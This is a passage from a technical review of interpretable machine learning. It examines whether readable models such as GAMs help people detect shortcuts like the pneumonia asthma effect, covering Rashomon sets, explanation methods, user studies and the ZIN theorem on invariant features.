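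Gjølbye and colleagues describe a partial remedy for linear models, the Pattern method, which replaces each weight with the covariance between that input and the model's output. In the sensor example, the covariance is the variance of $s$ for $x_1$ and zero for the suppressor, $x_2$. The method also helps with the nine asthma codes, because each code varies with the whole effect and not just with its own ninth of it. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* applied it to a 400-by-400 matrix of brain connections because the raw weights "cannot be directly interpreted". But the calculation requires the data as well as the model, and it can give a high score to an input the model ignores if that input is correlated with one the model uses.

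### Coefficients that answer different questions

Even when every input carries signal, the numbers beside them may not be comparable. Epidemiologists call the mistake of reading them all in the same way the "Table 2 fallacy", because the second table of a medical paper often lists every coefficient from one model. Westreich and Greenland (2013), in *The Table 2 Fallacy*, explain it with a study of whether HIV infection raises the risk of stroke:

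$$\text{log-odds of stroke} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{HIV} + \beta_2\,\text{smoking} + \beta_3\,\text{age}$$

Suppose that smoking and age both affect the risk of HIV infection and the risk of stroke, and that age also affects smoking. The HIV coefficient $\beta_1$ is then the total effect of HIV on stroke risk. But the smoking coefficient $\beta_2$ leaves out any effect that smoking has by making HIV infection more likely, and the age coefficient $\beta_3$ leaves out the effects of age that pass through smoking or HIV. If an unrecorded factor influences both smoking and stroke, $\beta_1$ is still valid, but $\beta_2$ and $\beta_3$ are biased. A reader can't tell from the formula which of these situations applies.

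According to *The Table 2 Fallacy*, a lesson on DAGitty, a website about causal diagrams, people can usually interpret at most one coefficient in a model as a total effect. *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* explains that this is because measuring different effects requires adjusting for different variables, but a single model applies the same adjustments to all of them. Epidemiologists choose the other inputs to isolate one effect, but developers of prediction models choose inputs for accuracy, so their models may have no coefficient that shows a total effect.

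This can hide a shortcut completely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lung disease worsens a patient's oxygen shortage by one grade, and that each grade adds 8 percentage points to the risk of death. Hospitals treat these patients early, which lowers the risk by 5 points. A linear model with columns for both the oxygen shortage and the disease has coefficients of +8 per grade of shortage and −5 for the disease. A doctor might recognise the −5 as an effect of treatment.

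If we remove the oxygen column and retrain the model, the coefficient for the disease becomes 8 − 5 = +3. This looks right because we expect a lung disease to raise the risk, but the number still includes the effect of treatment. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would expect the disease to add 3 points of risk, when without early treatment it adds 8. The problem is visible only in the first model, even though both are fully readable and trained on the same patients.

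In the talk *Table 2 Fallacy*, Tennant (2020) connects the fallacy to algorithms used for decisions and states the lesson in a subtitle, "interpretation needs more than transparency".

### Models too large to read

The pneumonia model could be shown in 56 plots. Caruana and colleagues' readmission model, trained on 195,901 patients, had 3,956 inputs and 4,456 terms. Reading every term once, at one minute each, would take 74 hours.

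Caruana and colleagues looked at the model's predictions for three patients rather than trying to examine the whole model. For each patient, they showed the six terms that raised risk most. They acknowledge that six terms can't fully explain a prediction. They consider the model intelligible partly because often fewer than 100 terms matter for any one patient.

Their figures allow an estimate of how much of a prediction the displayed terms leave out. About 8.9% of all patients returned within 30 days, which is −2.32 in log-odds. The patient with many inpatient visits had a predicted risk of 93%, or 2.63, so that patient's terms added up to 4.95. The six displayed terms contributed 1.49, or about 30% of that total, and the remaining 4,450 terms contributed the other 70%.

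This type of ranking is also poorly suited to finding an effect like the asthma one. It starts with the terms that raise risk most, so a term that misleadingly lowers risk falls at the other end. Even if the list were sorted by the size of each effect in either direction, an effect that the model has split across nine codes would rank low.

Still, Caruana and colleagues noticed an effect in the large model that resembles the asthma rule. Patients with 100 to 200 outpatient visits in the past year had a lower risk of readmission. Many of them were dialysis patients who came to the hospital once or twice a week, and the researchers attributed the lower risk to this regular care. But visit counts were among the model's most predictive inputs, so an analyst would probably look at them early. A similar effect in a rare diagnosis code could easily go unread. (Whether people recognise the faults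 that they do look at is a separate question.)

### One readable model among many

So far the reader has had one model to inspect, which is all that training usually returns. The other members of what Rudin calls the Rashomon set stay out of sight. For a given form of model, the set contains every version whose loss, including any penalties, is at most some threshold $\theta$:

$$R(\theta) = \{\, f \in F : L(f) \le \theta \,\}$$

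A common choice is $\theta = 1.01\,L^*$, where $L^*$ is the lowest loss of any model in $F$. The set then includes every model whose loss is within 1% of the lowest.

Models in the set can use different inputs. Zhang and colleagues simulated an outcome that depended directly on three inputs. One of these, $x_5$, was the square of another input, $x_3$, plus a little noise. A GAM that used $x_5$ had an average error of 0.528, and one that used $x_3$ instead had 0.539. Each average varied by about 0.01 between training runs, so accuracy hardly distinguishes the two models. If $x_3$ were forbidden or suspicious, a developer could publish the model with $x_5$, and nobody who read it would learn that $x_3$ predicts the outcome nearly as well.

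Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, developed the first method for approximating the Rashomon set of sparse GAMs. They treat each model's coefficients as a point and find the largest ellipsoid that fits almost entirely inside the set. They can then draw thousands of good models from the ellipsoid without retraining, and calculate the least and the most that any of them relies on a given input. In a diabetes dataset, blood glucose was important even in the good model that relied on it least. For a suspected shortcut, the maximum is more useful, because it can show that some good model relies on the shortcut even if the published model doesn't.

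Zhong and colleagues also examined a GAM fitted to intensive care data, whose curve for a measure of blood oxygen dipped suddenly near a value of 330. Of the 10,000 good models they sampled, 7,012 had a downward jump at that point, but some of the others jumped upward. Only about 0.012% of the patients fell into that range, so the models could disagree about it with almost no effect on their overall performance. Someone who had seen only the first model might have mistaken this noise for a treatment threshold.

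Similar tools now exist for other readable models:

| Tool | Kind of model | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) | Decision trees | Lists trees from best to worst, so a user can stop at any point |
| *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026) | Decision trees | Approximates the set faster; a modified version is guaranteed to include all the good rule lists up to a chosen length |
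| *ArborEnum* (2026) | Decision trees | Finds the exact set without first cutting continuous inputs into a few bands |
| *Falling Trees* (2026) | Falling rule lists, in which each rule covers people at lower risk than the one before | Approximates the set by sampling rules at random, as a baseline for its own method |

Many earlier searches relied on the bands, and *ArborEnum* reports that coarse bands can cause a search to miss many good trees and even important inputs. For example, if an analyst records a lab value only as low, medium or high, no tree in the search can show a jump in the middle of a band.

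The choice of threshold also matters. In the earlier illustration with a strong shortcut and three causal features, the best model had a penalized loss of 0.103 at a penalty of 0.01 per feature. The best model without the shortcut had a penalized loss of 0.134. A search limited to models within 0.005 of the best would find only models that use the shortcut, and the analyst might conclude that good predictions require it. The search would find the causal model only if the analyst raised the threshold to at least 0.031, and nothing in the training data justifies doing so.

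Exploring the set also brings back the problem of size. Zhong and colleagues ask how a person could comprehend so many models and suggest that a carefully designed interactive display might help. Zhang and colleagues still consider a collection of good models the best compromise at present. They would let subject experts choose among the models, since these experts may know which inputs have a causal role.

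### What the calculation settles

A reader can answer some questions about an inherently interpretable model with certainty, such as how it reached a particular prediction and how that prediction would change if one input value were different. If a column is absent from the formula, changing that column alone cannot change the prediction. A post-hoc explanation of a black box gives no such guarantee.

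An example from Haufe and colleagues shows that the formula does not establish why its pattern exists. Suppose a measurement $x_1$ equals the outcome $y$ minus an unrelated disturbance $x_2$, so that $x_1 = y - x_2$. The perfect model is $y = x_1 + x_2$. The perfect model is the same for a second dataset, in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ are a shop's morning and afternoon takings and $y$ is the day's total. But $x_2$ is part of the outcome in this second dataset, whereas it has no association with the outcome in the first.

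An analyst with the data table could tell these two cases apart by checking whether $x_2$ varies with $y$. For the asthma effect, even the table was not enough, because it had no column for the patients' care.

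## Do people find more faults with a readable model than with a black box?

The pneumonia project had no comparison group of doctors who looked for faults in the neural network. In later experiments, researchers showed models to people and measured what those people noticed.

### One model, with its formula shown or hidden

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They preregistered their hypotheses, recording them before collecting the data. Participants estimated the selling prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with help from a linear model.

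All participants saw the same eight facts about each apartment. Some also saw the model's coefficients (a "clear" model), while others saw only its predictions (a "black box"). The model used either two of the facts or all eight. The two-fact and eight-fact versions were built so that their rounded predictions matched on every apartment but one. Differences in people's answers therefore had to come from how the model was presented.

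The two-feature model was

$$\text{price in dollars} = 350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + 1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - 260{,}000$$

This formula explained 82% of the variation in prices, but it adds 350,000 dollars for every bathroom, however small the apartment. To exploit this, the researchers invented a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The formula predicts a price of 1,516,000 dollars, which participants saw rounded to 1.5 million. With one bathroom, the predicted price would be 816,000 dollars. A participant who noticed the odd layout should have estimated a price well below the model's, and the researchers expected people who could see the formula to do so more often.

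In the first experiment, participants studied 10 apartments with their true prices. For each of 12 new apartments, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and estimated the price themselves. People with the clear two-feature model were almost 0.9 standard deviations better than the others at guessing their model's predictions. But on ordinary apartments, they followed their model's predictions no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box did, even though participants would on average have done better by copying the model.

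People with a clear model corrected its prediction for the three-bathroom apartment *less* than people with a black box did. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues report test statistics for this outcome instead of standardised effect sizes, so the gaps in this table come from those statistics and the group sizes. A positive gap means that people with a clear model stayed closer to the inflated price.

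| Experiment | People compared | Odd apartment | Gap in standard deviations | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: New York prices | 998 | 726 square feet | 0.19 | 0.003 |
| 2: Prices divided by ten | 598 | 726 square feet | 0.34 | below 0.001 |
| 3: Own estimates before seeing the model | 802 | 726 square feet | 0.01 | 0.85 |
| 4: No warning | 397 | 726 square feet | 0.37 | below 0.001 |
| 4: No warning | 397 | 350 square feet | 0.35 | below 0.001 |
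| 4: Warning about the layout | 403 | 726 square feet | 0.00 | 0.996 |
| 4: Warning about the layout | 403 | 350 square feet | 0.16 | 0.10 |

The gap was about $37,000 on a prediction of $1.5 million in the first experiment and about $6,700 on a prediction of $150,000 in the second. By convention, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations is small and one of 0.5 is medium, so seeing the formula did modest harm. The experiments were large enough to detect a modest benefit, but none appeared.

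An invented apartment has no true price, so a smaller correction is a mistake only if the model overpriced the apartment. It seems safe to assume it did, because the apartment had three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The first two experiments also included a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. It had sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model predicted $1.19 million. People with a clear model missed the sale price by more than people with a black box, and people with no model came closest.

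### Why the formula did not help

A false belief may have helped the people with a black box. They guessed that the model would predict a lower price for the three-bathroom apartment than it did, apparently because they assumed it would account for the strange layout. Their guess was still on the screen when they gave their own estimate, and may have lowered that estimate. People with the clear two-feature formula could work out the model's high prediction and may have stayed near it.

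The third experiment fits this account. Participants estimated all 12 prices before they saw any model, their first estimates stayed on the screen, and the gap disappeared. But the gap came back in the fourth experiment, where nobody had to guess the model's prediction, so the guesses can't be the whole explanation.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the coefficients also distracted people from the apartment itself. In the fourth experiment, half of the participants saw a warning in red that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual and that they should take it into account. The warning led people to correct the model more and removed all or most of the gap between the clear model and the black box. The remaining gap of 0.16 on the smaller apartment isn't statistically significant, but an experiment of this size could easily miss a true gap that small.

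The results for the eight-feature model also suggest overload. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight coefficients were the worst at guessing the model's predictions and made the largest errors on ordinary apartments. The researchers did this analysis after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence than the preregistered tests. But if eight coefficients can overload people, the pneumonia model's 56 plots may do so too.

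Software could issue such warnings automatically by checking each case for rare combinations of inputs. This would help with unusual apartments but do little about shortcuts, which usually affect ordinary cases. For example, a typical pneumonia patient with asthma is not an outlier, so the software would not flag one.

These experiments provide limited evidence about shortcuts. The participants were laypeople who judged single predictions instead of auditing the model, and the researchers did not plant a misleading pattern in the training data. The model erred by applying a reasonable average value for bathrooms to an apartment where it made no sense, which is different from learning an effect of treatment. Doctors with a GAM of their own patients might do better or be just as distracted.

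The experimenters' own experience supports the advocates of readable models. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the odd apartments by reading the coefficients, which made it easy to see that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms. They say this would have been harder with a black box. So the coefficients helped people who were looking for weaknesses in the model, but not those who were using it to price an apartment. If this holds more widely, a readable model is more useful to someone who audits it before deployment than to someone who glances at it during each decision.

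Even an auditor could have misread the eight-feature version. It gave a negative weight to the total number of rooms, which corrected for the overlap with bedrooms and bathrooms. The researchers note that participants may have mistaken this for an error. A suppressor variable can cause the same kind of false alarm.

### Data scientists with GAMs and SHAP

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, studied data scientists, whose work is closer to auditing. They observed 11 and surveyed 197 about using a GAM software package and SHAP to uncover common problems in data and models. According to Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' summary, the data scientists over-trusted and misused both tools, and few could accurately describe what the tools' graphs showed.

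This is a more serious problem than the apartment experiments for the claim that readable models expose shortcuts, because the readers were professionals and their task was to find faults. Hostility towards readable models can't explain the result either, since Caruana was one of the researchers. But the readers over-trusted both tools, which doesn't show which tool reveals more. They were also experts in machine learning, not in the subject of the data. The doctors who explained the asthma rule were experts in medicine, not machine learning, and someone else had already picked out the rule as strange.

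### Explanations of a black box when nobody names the shortcut

Readable models might still be the better choice if people find even fewer faults with a black box and a post-hoc explanation. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested such explanations on image networks with planted shortcuts. For one shortcut, they pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of all children in one age group and trained a network to estimate age from the images. The other shortcuts were a striped pattern and a blurred background.

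To make sure a network had learned the shortcut, they added the signal to images the network had placed in other classes. They counted the network as flawed if this moved more than 85% of those images into the class associated with the signal. For a network to count as sound, fewer than 10% of the images could move, whichever signal was added.

They then tested three types of explanation:

- Heat maps mark the parts of an image that most affect the prediction.
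- Concept scores measure how strongly a prediction depends on a concept that the user chooses, such as "hospital tag".
- Influence rankings list the training images that did most to shape the prediction.

Each type of explanation could reveal the tag to someone who already suspected it. That person could run the heat map on a tagged image, choose the tag as a concept to test, or rank the training images for a tagged X-ray. Someone who didn't suspect the tag might do none of these.

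The heat maps could also lead a reader to miss a real shortcut or report one that did not exist. Adebayo and colleagues compared each map with an ideal one that marks only the shortcut, using an index where 1 means identical. For flawed hand X-ray networks, the four heat-map methods scored 0.65 to 0.81 on the tag but only 0.13 to 0.21 on the blur. They also scored 0.46 to 0.61 on tagged images when the network was sound, which means that they often highlighted a tag that the network ignored.

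The researchers also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants looked at a network that classified dog breeds and said, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), whether they would recommend it for use. The researchers told only some of them that the network might rely on a shortcut. The table gives the median ratings.

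| Explanation | Not told: sound network | Not told: flawed network | Told: sound network | Told: flawed network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation led uninformed participants to reject a flawed network, and that only concept scores led informed participants to reject it. That is correct if rejection means a rating below 3. But uninformed participants who saw an explanation rated the flawed network a point lower than those who saw none. With heat maps and concept scores, they also rated it a point below the sound network. This is weak evidence that they were suspicious, and it doesn't show that anyone had identified the shortcut.

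The informed participants gave the sound network a median of 3 in every condition, so knowing about possible shortcuts seems to have made them wary of sound networks as well. A study that counted only the flaws people found would miss this drawback.

### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that some explanations do contain information about unknown shortcuts. They objected that the earlier image-similarity measures are hard to interpret and can't be compared between types of explanation. In one of their tests, an artificial "explainer" that produced only noise scored almost the same as an ideal one (0.996 and 0.991) on the measure meant for unknown shortcuts.

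Their alternative replaces the human reader with a classifier. For each planted shortcut, they trained 100 flawed networks and 100 sound ones to recognise simple shapes. They then trained the classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind to tell whether an explanation came from a flawed network or a sound one. The score is the classifier's accuracy on explanations from the remaining 60 networks, where guessing would give 50%.

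| Explanation | Two-dimensional shapes | Three-dimensional shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Heat maps | 79.9% | 100% |
| Influential training images | 88.7% | 67.5% |
| Extracted concepts | 71.5% | 59.5% |

These results are for a small square in the corner of the image. On the three-dimensional shapes, the classifier recognised flawed networks perfectly, even from heat maps of images that had no square and belonged to an unrelated class. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those maps that would alert a person.

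However, the classifier was trained on explanations of 70 networks with exactly the shortcut it had to detect, each correctly labelled, so in that sense the shortcut was not unknown. An auditor who receives one network and has no labelled examples can't train such a classifier. The experiment shows that the explanations contain the information needed to detect the shortcut, at least in toy images. It had no human participants, so it doesn't show that people can use this information, and it doesn't contradict the finding that people struggle with these explanations.

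### What one patient's explanation rules out

Both of these studies used images, but most readable models work on tables. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask what an explanation of a single prediction can tell anyone about a model for tabular data. They start with a set $F$ of models that the user considers possible. Suppose that the true model $f$ makes a prediction for a patient $x_0$. The models that fit this prediction are

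$$F_{\text{predict}} = \{\, g \in F : g(x_0) = f(x_0) \,\}$$

Once the user also has an explanation $E(f, x_0)$, the possible models are

$$F_{\text{explain}} = \{\, g \in F_{\text{predict}} : E(g, x_0) = E(f, x_0) \,\}$$

The explanation is informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on a random sample of other patients. If it rules out none, the user has learned nothing certain about how the model treats anyone else.

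By this standard, SHAP is uninformative when the model could be a decision tree of any depth. A deep enough tree can match the explanation for one patient and still make any predictions for a finite sample of others. Adding any finite number of explanations doesn't help. SHAP becomes informative if the user knows an upper limit on the tree's depth.

The same negative result holds for a GAM whose curves are trees of unlimited depth, which is surprising because SHAP describes each term of a GAM exactly. For an input $j$, the SHAP value is

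$$\Phi_j(x) = f_j(x_j) - E[f_j(X_j)]$$

or the height of the curve at the patient's value, minus its average height. Suppose that a doctor sees a SHAP value of −0.3 for a patient with a creatinine level of 5.2. This gives the height of the curve at 5.2, but a curve with unlimited steps could be anywhere at 5.1 or 5.3. A graph of the whole curve would show the dip that Lengerich and colleagues found in the pneumonia data. The advantage of the GAM here comes from seeing the entire curve, and a user who receives only one explanation per patient loses it.

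The theorem assumes continuous inputs, so it does not cover a yes-or-no input such as asthma. If a user knows that a model is additive, the SHAP value for one patient with asthma is enough to work out the asthma effect for everybody. In a black box with interactions, the effect could be different for the next patient with asthma. So part of what makes an explanation useful is knowing that the model is simple, which the owner of a readable model can demonstrate, while users of a secret model have to take the owner's word for it.

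The theorem applies a strict standard, since it covers only what a user can conclude with certainty. Real models rarely behave as strangely between data points as they could. An analyst who plots SHAP values for thousands of patients would probably notice if most asthmatics had negative ones. Günther and colleagues accept that such explanations can be useful for exploring data and debugging, and they leave conclusions that hold only with high probability to future work. Their objection applies mainly to legal and safety-critical uses, where a person relies on a single explanation being correct.

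### How researchers noticed the X-ray shortcut

Rudin reports that researchers noticed their X-ray neural network was relying on the word "portable". She believes an interpretable model would have revealed this, but the researchers found it without one.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues used scans from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. About 34% of the Mount Sinai scans showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from each of the other two sources. A model trained on scans from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new scans from those places but only 0.815 on scans from Indiana. The researchers also found the metal token that Geirhos and colleagues describe.

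To test whether the network could be using the hospital as a clue, the researchers trained networks to identify which hospital a scan came from, and these were right more than 99.9% of the time. Predicting pneumonia in the combined Mount Sinai and NIH scans from the hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. The researchers also varied the pneumonia rates in the training data. When one hospital's rate was ten times the other's, the network did better on scans from the hospitals it was trained on, but not on scans from Indiana. Heat maps highlighted the corners of the images, where technicians place the metal token.

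The heat maps alone would have been weak evidence, because Adebayo and colleagues found that such maps can highlight a tag that a network ignores. The tests on other hospitals and the altered pneumonia rates made the case much stronger. These tests required data from a third hospital and researchers who thought of the hospital as a possible clue, but none required a readable model.

It is also unclear what an interpretable model would have shown. A GAM with one curve per pixel would be unreadable, so a developer would need another kind of model, perhaps one that compares parts of a scan with parts of training images. If such a model displayed the word "portable" as a reason for its prediction, a reader would probably object. In a table, the same information might appear as a column called "portable scanner" with a positive weight. A doctor might well accept that weight because hospitals use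 portable scanners for patients too ill to move, even though the column shows where the patient was rather than what is in the lungs.

Rudin's remark is therefore plausible when the shortcut is a word on an image, but this case can't confirm it. The case shows that a determined team can find a shortcut in a black box, but not how many other developers had similar networks and never ran the tests.

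### A trial that would compare the two directly

None of these experiments tests whether subject-matter experts are more likely to find a shortcut in a readable model than in a black box that has learned the same shortcut.

A direct trial could start with a table of simulated or altered patient records in which the researchers control the misleading pattern. They might plant a treatment effect like the one for asthma, train a GAM and a black box of similar accuracy, and confirm that both rely on it. They would then assign doctors at random to one of four conditions:

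1. the GAM with all its graphs;
2. the black box with SHAP values plotted for every patient;
3. the black box with its predictions only;
4. the black box together with a GAM fitted to the same records.

The fourth condition matters because a hospital can learn from a readable model without deploying it. If doctors found the shortcut equally often in the first and fourth conditions, the benefit would come from using a GAM to examine the data, and the hospital could get that benefit while keeping the black box.

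The doctors should not know which pattern is false, or whether there is one. Some should receive models without a planted shortcut so that the researchers can count false alarms. A doctor who objects to every unexpected curve will find every visible shortcut but also remove many real effects. The researchers should also ask the doctors to name the shortcut, not just give a rating, since a low rating could reflect general distrust. They could then repeat the test with the effect spread over several columns, where a GAM's graphs may be least helpful.

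If 60% of specialist doctors found the shortcut with the GAM and 40% with the black box, such a trial would need about 100 of them in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a smaller difference would require far more.

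## Does recognising a shortcut require knowledge from outside the data?

In a trial with a planted shortcut, the researchers know which pattern is false, but a hospital that finds a strange effect in its own records does not know in advance whether to trust it. The pneumonia project's doctors judged the asthma effect dangerous because they knew how hospitals treat asthmatics. The table did not record that treatment, so nobody could have reached their conclusion from the table alone.

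### Two worlds with the same records

Suppose that 5% of asthmatics in a hospital's pneumonia records died, compared with 11% of other patients (these numbers are invented). In log-odds, these risks are −2.94 and −2.09. If the groups are otherwise alike, every well-fitted model will give asthma an effect of about −0.85. That effect could have at least two explanations.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
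| Why fewer asthmatics die | Asthma protects people with pneumonia | All asthmatics get intensive care, which prevents 80% of their deaths |
| Asthmatics' risk in the records | 5% | 25% × 0.2 = 5% |
| Asthmatics' risk at home | 5% | 25% |
| Other patients' risk, in hospital or at home | 11% | 11% |
| Deaths if 1,000 asthmatics stay at home | 50 | 250 |

Asthmatics are the safest patients to send home in world A and the most dangerous in world B, where a hospital that followed the model would cause 200 extra deaths for every 1,000 asthmatics.

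The table doesn't record who received intensive care. If $t$ stands for the care a patient received, the death rate in the records is

$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma}) = \sum_t P(t \mid \text{asthma})\, P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma}, t)$$

The data determine only the left side. In world B, every asthmatic received intensive care, so the 25% risk without it is multiplied by zero and does not affect the total.

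Training takes the table as its input, so it produces the same model in both worlds. The same is true of everything that anyone calculates from the table or the model, including the shape functions, SHAP values, held-out accuracy and the whole Rashomon set. Imagine a program that searches for shortcuts and raises an alarm on 90% of the tables from world B. It must also raise an alarm on 90% of the tables from world A, where there is nothing wrong. More patients would not help, as Bayes' rule makes clear:

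$$\frac{P(B \mid \text{table})}{P(A \mid \text{table})} = \frac{P(B)}{P(A)} \times \frac{P(\text{table} \mid B)}{P(\text{table} \mid A)}$$

The last fraction is exactly 1, so someone who thought the two worlds equally likely before seeing the records of 14,199 patients should still think so afterwards.

But a doctor doesn't need to be certain of world B to act on it. An asthmatic's expected risk at home is 5% plus 20% times the probability of world B, which exceeds other patients' 11% once that probability passes 30%. A reasonable suspicion is therefore enough to stop the hospital from sending asthmatics home first. A readable model helps by showing people which effect to suspect.

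Real tables have many more columns, which reduce the number of explanations that fit the data. To get down to one, though, the analyst usually has to assume something about how the data arose. Suppose the hospital adds a column for intensive care. In world B every asthmatic has a "yes" in it, so there is still no record of an asthmatic who went without. If doctors had withheld intensive care from a few asthmatics, an analyst could compare them with the rest, but only by assuming that the doctors hadn't picked the mildest cases.

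### One effect, two purposes

Someone who knew which world they were in would still need to know the model's purpose to say whether it was faulty. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana describes the unrepaired pneumonia model as "correct for actuarial use". An insurer that wants to forecast deaths among asthmatic inpatients needs the 5% figure in both worlds, as long as hospitals keep treating asthmatics as they do now. A hospital deciding whom to send home needs the 25% figure in world B.

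According to Cooper and colleagues, a company called MediQual collected the pneumonia records mainly to compare hospitals' death rates after adjusting for how ill the patients were. Risk under usual care is a sensible benchmark for that comparison, but it became misleading when researchers used the same records to decide who needed hospital care at all. Caruana (2017) concludes that using data for a purpose they were not designed for will always be risky.

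The formal definition in *Navigating Shortcuts* also depends on outside knowledge. It starts from a set of features that are relevant to the task and classes any correlation between the outcome and a feature outside that set as spurious, even a perfect one. Someone has to supply the set, because it can't be calculated from the data.

### The ZIN theorem

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove a general result of this kind in *ZIN*. They consider data from several environments, such as hospitals or periods, merged into one table without a record of which environment each row came from. They call a feature "invariant" if it directly causes the outcome, because its relationship with the outcome then stays the same when anything else changes. They call all other predictive features "spurious".

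Their example has two yes-or-no features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and a yes-or-no outcome $Y$. In the first process, $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$. In the second, $X_2$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_1$. This table presents the environments as two hospitals of equal size and shows how often each feature matches the outcome.

| | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| First process: $X_1$ (the cause) | 75% | 75% | 75% |
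| First process: $X_2$ | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| Second process: $X_1$ | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| Second process: $X_2$ (the cause) | 85% | 85% | 85% |

The two processes produce identical merged data. In both, the two features are right together in 63.75% of cases, only $X_1$ is right in 11.25%, only $X_2$ in 21.25%, and neither in 3.75%. The hospital labels show which feature is stable. Without them, a learner has to produce the same model for both processes, so whichever features it uses, it will rely on a spurious one in at least one process.

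Lin and colleagues then built both processes from images of handwritten digits, with shape as $X_1$ and colour as $X_2$. In the test images, the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time. Ordinary training used no information about environments. A method called EIIL estimated them from the behaviour of a first, biased model. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which is designed to find features that work equally well in every environment, was given the true environment labels.

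| Method | Test accuracy when shape is the cause | Test accuracy when colour is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL (inferred environments) | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM (true environments) | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL works on the first dataset, a common benchmark, because it assumes that a first model will rely mainly on the spurious feature, which is true there. On the second dataset, the same assumption leads EIIL to discard the real cause.

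The theorem extends the example to any distribution in which the spurious features are related to the outcome. Its proof relies on the chain rule of probability. If $X_v$ is the invariant feature and $X_s$ the spurious one, then

$$P(X_v, X_s, Y) = P(X_s)\; P(Y \mid X_s)\; P(X_v \mid Y, X_s)$$

The right side can be used to generate data by drawing $X_s$ first, then $Y$ from $X_s$, and finally $X_v$ from both. This reproduces the original data exactly, but with $X_s$ as the cause instead of $X_v$. If there are several invariant features, the proof swaps only one of them.

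The proof is sound, and it is short because the chain rule holds for every distribution. Its strength depends on treating every such recipe as a possible causal explanation, however contrived. An analyst who can rule out some recipes in advance may be able to tell the features apart, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge this by calling for further assumptions or information.

The theorem doesn't quite cover the asthma case. It is about which recorded columns cause the outcome, but asthma affects the risk of death in both worlds, lowering it in A and raising it in B. By Lin and colleagues' definition, it could count as invariant in both. The two worlds differ in the effect of a treatment that nobody recorded, so the asthma case needs the separate argument above.

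### What kind of extra information is enough?

ZIN is also the name of a method, which needs one more piece of information about each row, $Z$. This could be the date, the place, or a note that somebody made when collecting the data. The algorithm uses $Z$ to divide the rows into groups, and then minimises

$$\text{error} + \lambda \sum_k \big(\text{shared model's error in group } k - \text{error of group } k\text{'s own model}\big)$$

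If a feature relates to the outcome in the same way in every group, a model fitted to one group alone predicts no better than the shared model, and the penalty is zero. The algorithm searches for the grouping that maximises the penalty and for the features that keep it small. Lin and colleagues prove that this selects exactly the invariant features if $Z$ meets two conditions. They write $H(Y \mid X)$ for the uncertainty about the outcome once $X$ is known, and $\rho(Z)$ for a grouping based on $Z$.

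1. For every possible grouping, $H(Y \mid X_v, \rho(Z)) = H(Y \mid X_v)$. Once the real causes are known, the group adds no information about the outcome.
2. For each spurious feature $X_s^k$, some grouping makes $H(Y \mid X_s^k) - H(Y \mid X_s^k, \rho(Z))$ at least as large as a positive constant $C$. The feature's relationship with the outcome has to differ somewhere.

The proof also assumes that the model is flexible enough to fit the data, that every feature carries some information the others lack, and that adding one feature can't hide another's instability. Under similar assumptions, the two conditions are also necessary. If the first condition fails, the method selects a set of features that leaves out a real cause, and if the second fails, it keeps a shortcut.

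In the first process of the two-hospital example, the hospital label meets both conditions. It adds nothing to $X_1$, and it reduces the uncertainty left by $X_2$ from 0.610 to 0.595 bits. Because this reduction is small, $\lambda$ must exceed about 24 before the method does better with $X_1$ alone than with both features. The right value of $\lambda$ depends on how much the shortcut varies, which the merged table doesn't show.

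Lin and colleagues show that several obvious ways of making $Z$ from the table itself break the first condition. If an analyst splits the patients into those who died and those who survived, the outcome is certain within each group, so even a real cause appears to have a different relationship to the outcome in each group. Giving every row its own weight, as EIIL does, fails for a similar reason.

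Someone therefore has to choose $Z$, which takes some causal knowledge because $Z$ must not be a direct cause or a direct effect of the outcome. In one test, models were trained to recognise types of land cover from satellite data from other continents, then tested on data from Africa. Accuracy was 58.3% with ordinary training, 62.5% with ZIN using climate as $Z$, and 66.1% with ZIN using latitude and longitude. Lin and colleagues explain that climate carries information about land cover, which violates the condition on $Z$.

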